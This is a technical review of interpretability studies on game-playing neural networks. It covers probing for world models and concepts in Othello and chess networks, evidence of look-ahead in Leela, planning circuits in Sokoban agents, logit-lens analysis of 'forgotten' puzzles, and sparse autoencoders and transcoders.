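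Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test without labelled examples, and that the models learned similar features of it. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. The similarity across models makes it unlikely that the result depends on a peculiarity of one design.

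How much this proves depends on whether a model of the game means only keeping track of the discs or also working out legal moves by a general rule. The network could encode the board and still find legal moves through a collection of special cases. Nanda and colleagues found hints of several separate mechanisms for predicting legal moves late in the game, which would be consistent with this. The agreement between seven models doesn't rule it out, since all of them could have learned similar special cases.

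Li and colleagues found that training data affects how a network's predictions depend on the encoded board. This dependence was very different in a network trained on artificially generated games and one trained on championship games. If the networks had simply learned the rules, one would expect them to be more alike. Predicting legal moves also doesn't require judging which moves are good, so an accurate internal board isn't evidence that the network plays well.

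### Probe accuracy and importance for play

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested whether the concepts a probe reads most accurately are the ones that matter most to Stockfish's neural network. They trained one version of the network on a full set of positions and six others on sets from which they had removed every position with a particular concept. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the full version, and they measured the concept's importance by how many Elo points the restricted version lost.

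| Concept removed from training | Score against the full version | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

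The researchers made up the last concept, expecting it not to matter, and its effect is within the margin of error. The other results mostly agree with chess books, which value a pair of bishops more than a pair of knights.

Probe accuracy correlated only moderately with these losses, at 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a small neural network. The pair of bishops and the pair of knights had almost the same probe accuracy, although removing the bishops caused twice the loss. For the less important concepts, accuracy hardly changed even in the versions that had never trained on a position with the concept. A probe can therefore succeed on a concept that the network had no opportunity to learn, probably because the piece locations are still easy to read after only two layers.

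Comparing the full and restricted versions worked better. With the linear probe, the drop in accuracy after removing a concept from training had a correlation of 0.83 with the concept's importance. With the neural probe, the correlation was 0.92. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, the control many researchers recommend, didn't help. But six concepts are too few for precise correlations. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73, and 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. Removing positions may also have kept the networks from learning other useful things, which would make a concept look more important than it is.

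Pálsson and Björnsson also showed that a linear probe can miss information that is present. They trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. The numbers still contained this information, because the network rebuilt the position from them alone and the rebuilt position showed whether there was a queen. A probe with two hidden layers more accurately reflected what the numbers contained.

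### Concepts from shuffled starting positions

Chess960 is chess with the pieces on each side's back row shuffled at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to test whether a network's concepts carry over to unfamiliar positions. They examined the largest searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues, which has 18 layers.

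Their standard positions came from an existing test suite in which each position has a strategic theme label. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers fitted three kinds of probe to the standard positions and tested them on both sets. The table gives the accuracy of two of them, an ordinary linear probe and a probe that looks for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it.

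| Concept | Linear probe, standard | Linear probe, Chess960 | Concept direction, standard | Concept direction, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing queenside pawns | 77.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing kingside pawns | 77.2% | 70.4% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 70.6% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 79.6% | 67.9% | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9% | 63.3% | 78.3% | 71.3% |
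| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8% | 72.6% | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20%. Across all three kinds of probe, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. Only 4 of the 18 comparisons reach 10 points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an understanding of the concepts.

However, the probes were trained on standard positions, so the probes rather than the network may be why the results didn't carry over. Training them on Chess960 positions instead gave even lower accuracy for several concepts, but 240 positions provide little training data. The third probe, a small neural network that took far more activations as input, did worse than the simpler ones throughout, which also suggests a shortage of examples. Since the study reports no results for an untrained network, readers can't tell how much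 of the accuracy comes from what the network learned.

The study also reports that concepts become harder to detect in deeper layers, with accuracy falling from about 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the deeper layers work in an "alien" way. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline for some concepts in AlphaZero and suggested simpler explanations, that the network either had finished using the information or stored it in another form. A layer near the output mainly helps evaluate moves and may no longer need a separate record of knight outposts.

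Lomasov and colleagues say that the network's strength falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, but they report no games that measure this, so their results can't show whether worse concept encoding accompanies weaker play.

### What success and failure allow one to conclude

When a probe clearly beats its controls, the layer contains readable information about the concept or about something that usually accompanies it. The two are hard to separate because changing one concept in a chess position tends to change others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so a tester can't change the threat to the queen without changing something else.

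Editing the activations, as in the Othello experiments, avoids this problem and tests whether the network uses the encoding. However, the edited activations may be unlike any that arise in real positions, in which case the output may mean little. An edit is most convincing when it produces the specific moves that fit the new position, because random damage would be unlikely to do that.

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not find this definition of the concept at this layer with the examples it had. Othello-GPT, for example, represented the board in a form that the first linear probes were not trained to detect. To argue that a network lacks a concept, a researcher would need to try other definitions, other layers and more flexible probes, and then show that the network also chooses wrong moves in positions where finding the right one requires the concept.

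## Looking for look-ahead inside the network

A bot that plays only from the policy of a Leela network, without search, has reached a blitz rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network could play this well by looking ahead, which means computing later moves during its single pass and using them to choose the first one. Or it could recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, such as a knight that can attack the king and queen at once, without working out what happens next.

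Win rates and puzzle scores can't separate these explanations, since both predict good moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about later moves, and damaging that information should change its choice of first move. If it only recognises patterns, there is less reason to expect activations on the square where a later move lands to affect that choice more than activations on other squares. A network could also look ahead in some positions and rely on pattern recognition in others.

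### Puzzles that need calculation

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested these predictions on a 15-layer Leela transformer. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variation has at least three moves. They count each side's move separately, so the third move is the solving player's second. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

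To find puzzles that are hard to solve by simple patterns, they used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the solving player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The strong network gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

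About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in 40. Jenner and colleagues explain in the conference version that they left out puzzles Leela fails because they test for signs of one particular line. In a failed puzzle, nobody knows which of the many wrong lines to test for.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another to see which ones change the output. Here it needs a second position almost the same as the puzzle but in which the puzzle's solution no longer works. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept boards that lowered Leela's probability for the original solution below 10% but had little effect on the weak network's probability for it. They dropped boards on which the solving player was clearly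 better off, because the alteration had often just made some other move very strong. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weak network's policy least.

In the example, the altered board differs at h6. This square is on the same file as h4, so a change there can determine whether the rook gives mate.

The test then has four steps.

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability p of the correct move.
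2. Run it on the altered board and record the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with those from the altered board. The other 63 squares keep their own activations at that layer.
4. Measure how far the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

The researchers repeated this for every square and layer. In the example, h6 had the largest effect in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. They expected the results for h6 and g6, because the two inputs differ only at h6 and the network calculates a move's final score from its starting and destination squares. The result for h4 is more surprising, because the rook is still on d4 and doesn't reach h4 until the third move.

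The other puzzles showed the same pattern on average. Patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.55, which reduces 50% to 37%.

The destination of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious to matter, or the first move may look just as good without information about the best reply.

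### From the third move to the first

If the network uses information stored at h4 to choose the knight move, that information has to get from h4 to g6. To find out how it gets there, the researchers patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, known as L12H12, had by far the largest average effect.

Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention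 weights, so it is remarkable that a single one matters this much in any puzzle, although in most puzzles the network did not depend on it.

Another ablation tested whether the network computes what a piece could do after the third move. It used piece-movement heads like those Monroe and Chalmers plotted, each of which follows the moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they would block all information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to d4. The network could then still represent the move, but would have trouble computing what the rook attacks from h4.

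They ran this test only on puzzles that continue after the third move, so the g6 puzzle illustrates the method but was not included. In 60% of the tested puzzles, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. These results are hard to explain by patterns on the current board, because the piece has not yet reached the square whose connections matter.

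### Reading the third move from the activations

The last test used a probe to check whether the activations show what the third move is. The probe works in two steps. It first gives every square y a score as the possible destination of the third move:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first))

Here h(y) is the list of activations at y, h(first) is the list at the first move's destination, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. As in an attention head, the softmax function then turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the second step, another probe of the same form starts from the third move's destination and predicts which square the piece comes from. In the example, the first probe should predict h4 from g6, and the second should predict d4 from h4.

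The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The first step found the correct destination in 92% of cases when it used the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe can't be working out the move by itself. But the network could still have learned to mark important squares for some reason other than look-ahead. The 92% also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a nearly forced line. In ordinary positions, the third move often depends on which of several replies the opponent chooses.

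### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. He labelled each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, in order, giving each new square the next number. The g6 puzzle is type 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere.

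Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on the two moves before the fifth.

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's destination |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
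| The opponent moves, and the player captures the piece that just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The third move followed the same order in shorter puzzles. This suggests that the network handles third and fifth moves similarly, without a separate mechanism for each distance. For the seventh move, the patching effects were small, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The opponent's moves again had no clear effect of their own under patching, although probes could predict them well. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square doesn't disrupt.

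The important heads also varied. L12H12 mattered most in type 112, especially when the line ended in checkmate. In some longer puzzles, it carried information directly from the fifth move's destination to the first move's square, and in a few, from the seventh move's destination. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more important in longer lines without checkmate. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head stood out. Some types didn't fit the pattern. In type 12334, for example, L12H12 mainly carried information from the third move, although Cruz's rule predicted the fifth.

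Cruz then looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. He needed puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves at least 30% each and was confident about how both lines would continue. Only about 600 of four million Lichess puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if each third move counts in favour of the first move in its own line. L12H12 also seemed to carry information separately within each line. However, the results come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line.

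### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have described the computation in more detail for Sokoban, a single-player puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

The networks in these studies have three convolutional layers with a memory. The layers run three times before each action, and their activations carry over to the next action. A computation can therefore continue over several actions, whereas Leela has only a single pass. Training rewarded the networks for solving levels but gave them no explicit model of how an action changes the level.

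In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to help choose its actions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and other probes to predict the player's own steps. Both kinds of probe were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board alone.

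When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network replaced a short route that didn't work with a longer one, or reassigned a box to another target. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though this part of the evidence consists of examples.

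Extra time to compute improved the player's plans. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, partly by preventing early pushes that made the level unsolvable. Without forced waiting, the player sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Six waiting steps removed about 75% of these early circles, so most of the circles probably gave the network more time to compute.

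To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the first step of the long route at the start of that route. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

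| Layer | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random directions varied widely between sets, but the probe directions did better on average in every layer. These levels were simple and made for the test. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the change worked in any of the three other directions that didn't immediately block the level. If they stopped intervening after forcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

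Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then found that the plan can be read without probes (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one activation per square. In many of them, a high activation means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

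Some of the weights between the channels extend a planned route one square at a time, and others let it turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes lead from the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. After the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. A network that had only memorised board patterns would be unlikely to do this.

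Whether the network also searches is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign of such values and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations work somewhat like values, because they determine which route the network keeps. But the activations don't measure a route's length. The network usually picks a short route because that route connects the box to the target first.

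### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

The chess evidence is less complete, and the choice of positions is one reason for caution. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles where look-ahead may work but be overridden. They point out that neither set of puzzles was selected for the presence of a look-ahead mechanism. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the selection created the effect, because the filters used only the networks' outputs and didn't require h4 to matter more than other squares. But the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, where many positions have no forced line.

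The effects also vary widely between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece. Jenner and colleagues report the two groups separately, and most effects are much weaker when the squares differ. In that group, removing L12H12's link from the third move to the first had less effect than removing all its other links. The evidence for this route therefore comes mainly from sacrifices, and Cruz's results by puzzle type confirm that no single mechanism covers all the puzzles.

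The main dispute is over what the network does with information about later moves. In a post about the study, Jenner describes the network as considering future moves to decide on its current one. Patching and ablation support this modest claim, but they don't show that Leela searches, meaning that it compares different lines and picks the best. Jenner and colleagues list this gap among the limits of their work, and they also don't have a precise account of how the look-ahead works.

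A sceptic could accept all the measurements and still call the process pattern recognition. Leela may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach the h-file, and recognising this pattern could also involve sending information from h4 to g6. The piece-movement heads are harder to explain this way, because they seem to compute what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached. The sceptic would also have to explain why the same head handles third and fifth moves in similar ways.

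Some of Cruz's other results favour the sceptic. He made simple puzzles in which two first moves both force mate on the third move, a situation he couldn't find among the Lichess puzzles. Leela sometimes chose neither. A general look-ahead procedure should find such short mates even in unfamiliar positions. However, Leela may have preferred another winning move, which would make the failure weaker evidence against look-ahead. Cruz says his study can't settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing the network on positions absent from its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules, where memorised patterns should help less.

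## Following a decision from layer to layer

The look-ahead tests show that information about later moves can affect Leela's choice, but they do not show how that choice changes across the 15 layers. Researchers have tracked the change with the logit lens, which computes a complete policy from the activations of any layer, and with sparse features, which divide a layer's computation into small parts that a person can try to name.

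### A policy from every layer

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens for language models in 2020. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. Each layer of this network has an attention part, followed by a feed-forward part that transforms each square's activations separately. Each part adds its output to the activations h that it received, and the network rescales the sum:

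h after attention = Norm(2.34 · h + Attention(h))

h after feed-forward = Norm(2.34 · h + FeedForward(h))

Because each part only adds to what is already there, the output stage can compute a somewhat meaningful policy from an inner layer's activations. To read the policy at layer 5, the researchers set the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward parts to zero. The activations then pass through only the remaining rescaling steps before the output stage computes a policy from all 64 squares as usual. The researchers kept the learned scaling factors in the rescaling steps but removed the added constants. Keeping the constants changed puzzle scores by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

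This version of the lens requires no training. Some alternatives train a small model to predict the final policy from an inner layer, which would tend to hide any disagreement between that layer and the final policy. But like a probe, the lens can miss information stored in a form it can't decode.

The researchers entered each layer's policy in a tournament as a separate player. Each pair played from 200 openings, once with each colour, and always chose the most probable move. The researchers used a Leela network with a known rating of 2292 to set the rating scale. The policies also played other programs on Lichess. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the last one before the output.

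| Policy read from | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Full network | 2268 | 2099 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until layer 10 and then climbs steeply. The last layer adds 598 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 97% against the policy from layer 13.

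The network's ranking of the moves also settles late, and up to about layer 12 it correlates little with the final ranking. Early policies are about as concentrated on a few moves as late ones, so the later layers do more than raise the probability of an early favourite. In one mate-in-two position, the policy favoured queen moves at the input and captures in the first few layers. The winning knight sacrifice took the lead at layer 6 with 26.7%. It lost the lead to a queen check at layers 9 and 10 and again to a rook move at layer 12, but finished with 87.5%.

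### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, the network finds the correct move at an inner layer but outputs a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In their main example, the player to move can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen.

| Policy read from | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
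| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% | 0.30% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.31% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Both quiet queen moves lose. The value output gives a 96.0% chance of a loss in the puzzle position, but a 99.8% chance of a win after the capture. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value was also better after the solution than after the move the policy chose. This fits the earlier finding that Leela solves more puzzles when it chooses moves by value.

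On the 10,000 Lichess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, 57% of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. The researchers then applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to a larger collection and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could finish the combination if someone else started it. Of these forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, but the filters select for sacrifices, so the comparison between 57% and 26% is more informative. The network preferred a quiet move in 68.3% of these forgotten puzzles, and almost half of the 8,648 end in checkmate.

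To check whether a failure of look-ahead could explain these cases, the researchers repeated the patching, ablation and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the destinations of later moves again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of puzzles, cutting the one link in head L12H12 from the third move's destination to the first move's had more effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The causal effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

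These results show that look-ahead is usually present, but not that it produced the solution at the inner layer. In the main example, the queen capture already ranked first at layer 0. Early layers favour captures in general, so an inner layer can rank the right move first merely because it is a capture.

To better estimate how often look-ahead mattered, the researchers ran a further ablation on 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting the corresponding link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that cut each head's strongest other link. These are lower bounds, since information can take other routes. The results support the claim that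 the network sometimes works out a solution and then drops it, but they don't establish how many of the 8,648 puzzles this happens in.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention part, so the final feed-forward part overturned it.

### The shift towards safe moves

Since the output so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured what each layer prefers using the Stockfish 8 concepts from McGrath and colleagues' probes, such as king safety and threats. For a concept c, a layer's preference is

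Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. Suppose an attacking move raises the score for the player's own threats by 0.40 pawns and a quiet move leaves it unchanged. A layer that gives the attacking move 75% and the quiet move 25% has a preference of 0.30 for threats. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its preference drops to 0.10.

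Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. Late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift matches the pattern in forgotten puzzles but is only a correlation, so the researchers used steering to test whether the late layers' preference for defence causes the failures.

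For each concept and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for the concept. Averaged over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares, this gave a direction v of length 1. They then changed the activations of every square to

h′ = h + α · N · v

where N is the average length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength and sign. With α = −0.5, the added vector is half as long as typical activations, so this is not a small adjustment. To avoid choosing a setting that happened to suit the test puzzles, they selected the strength on half of the 10,000 puzzles and measured the result on the other half, with 200 random splits.

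The best setting changed layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random directions had much less effect. When the researchers applied this setting to all 10,000 puzzles with α = −0.5, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had solved. The setting also recovered 71.7% of the larger collection of forgotten puzzles. The researchers had not used this collection to choose the setting, and they removed the 53 puzzles that appear in both sets.

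In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519 gains, this implies about 280 of the first kind and 240 of the second, so steering does more than restore lost solutions. It seems to make the network more likely to play forcing moves, which are often correct in puzzles because of how puzzles are chosen. The result doesn't show that the steered network would play better in ordinary games.

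The researchers considered a related objection, that "reducing safety" might just mean favouring captures, checks and sacrifices. The solution starts with one of these in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Across 31 concepts, those that best distinguished such moves tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relation predicted. Favouring these moves may therefore explain some of the effect, but probably not all.

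Exposing the opponent's king was the most useful concept to steer at layer 2. Increasing the preference for it raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, the correct move's probability hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared only in the final layer. The early change therefore worked mainly by keeping the final layer from suppressing a move that was already there.

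### What training would have asked for

Leela's policy learns to imitate search, so if the search itself favored quiet moves in these positions, the network would be behaving as trained. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits.

On average, the solution received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have pushed the policy strongly towards the solution. The researchers think the positions most likely never came up, and that the network carried over a preference that suits the positions it trained on.

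Comparing layer 13 with the output supports this explanation. The policy from layer 13 was closer to the training target than the output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. Removing the last layer would therefore fix some errors but introduce many more, as expected given that the layer adds 598 rating points.

The researchers also tested how much these errors affect the full engine. They compared the normal engine with a version that took its policy from layer 13 but kept the normal value output. The table shows how often each played the first move of the solution.

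| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, normal policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

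The first row contains 0% and 100% because of how the two sets were defined. When the normal program searches eight positions, it misses almost half of the forgotten puzzles, but with 2,048 it misses fewer than one in a hundred. Search corrects the policy here because the value is accurate once the right move is on the board. Forgetting therefore mostly means that the full engine needs more computing time, while a program that plays from the policy alone would miss the win.

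Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and the researchers measured them only one move ahead.

### Sparse features and positions with known contents

The logit lens shows when a move gains or loses probability, but not which computations are responsible. Looking at single activations seldom helps, because a network can represent more properties than it has activations by giving each property its own combination of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. It is a small network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few learned directions:

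x ≈ Σ f(i) · d(i) + b

Each direction d(i) is a feature, and f(i), which is never negative, says how active it is. The autoencoder computes all the f(i) from x and learns by minimising

‖x − reconstruction‖ + λ Σ f(i)

The first part of the autoencoder's training loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder gets no labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature means. It might learn a feature for a knight on f3 or one for a concept that has no name.

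There is no agreed list of the features an autoencoder should find in language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) therefore studied Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, because software can compute the true board state in these games. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on activations from the sixth of eight layers. Their list of chess properties had 768 entries for piece locations (12 types of piece on 64 squares), plus strategic properties such as pins.

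They scored the features by precision and recall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 positions have a knight on f3, and a feature is active in 100 positions, 95 of which have the knight. Its precision is 95% (95 of the 100 positions where it is active), and its recall is 47.5% (95 of the 200 positions with the knight). The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.63. One test, called coverage, takes the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for each property and averages these scores.

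The other test, reconstruction, measures how accurately the features together can rebuild the whole board. It uses every feature that has at least 95% precision for some property in one set of 1,000 games, then checks the rebuilt boards on another 1,000. The knight feature above would count despite its modest F1 score, and other features could identify the knights it misses. Reconstruction can therefore succeed when several narrow features together identify a property, whereas coverage depends on how well a single feature identifies it.

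Many of the features reflected only the text of the recorded moves, but one detected a knight on f3, another detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and a third picked out moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. Karvonen and colleagues also used the tests to improve training. The ordinary penalty is the same for one feature with an activity of 4 as for four features with an activity of 1. They raised each activity in the penalty to a power p, which they gradually lowered from 1 to 0.2. At 0.2, the penalty is 1.32 for the single feature and 4 for the four together, which pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features. This did about as well as a rival method that needs more computation.

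The researchers acknowledge that these tests have a built-in bias. Software can locate the knights, but nobody knows which properties the network uses. The tests don't count a feature that represents a useful pattern missing from the list, but they do count one that represents a listed property, even if the network doesn't use it.

### Replacing the layers of Leela

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. To follow a decision, researchers also need to know how each layer turns its input into its output. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for every feed-forward and attention part of a Leela network called BT4. BT4 has 15 layers, like the network Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied, but is larger.

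For each feed-forward part, they trained a transcoder, which takes the input x and predicts the output y:

z = the 30 largest values of (A·x + a), with all others set to zero

y ≈ B·z + b

The learned matrix A determines which features are active on a square, and B determines what each of them adds to the output.

For attention, they used many tiny attention heads, each of which passes on a single number. On square i, such a head has the activity

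z(i) = Σ w(i,j) · (v·x(j))

Here w(i,j) is the attention weight from square j to square i, and v picks out one property of the activations x(j). The terms of the sum show which squares the information came from. If a head is active on h7 mostly because of a bishop on d3, the term for d3 will be the largest. Each of the 30 replacements has 16,384 features, for a total of nearly half a million, and about 30 features in each replacement are active on a square.

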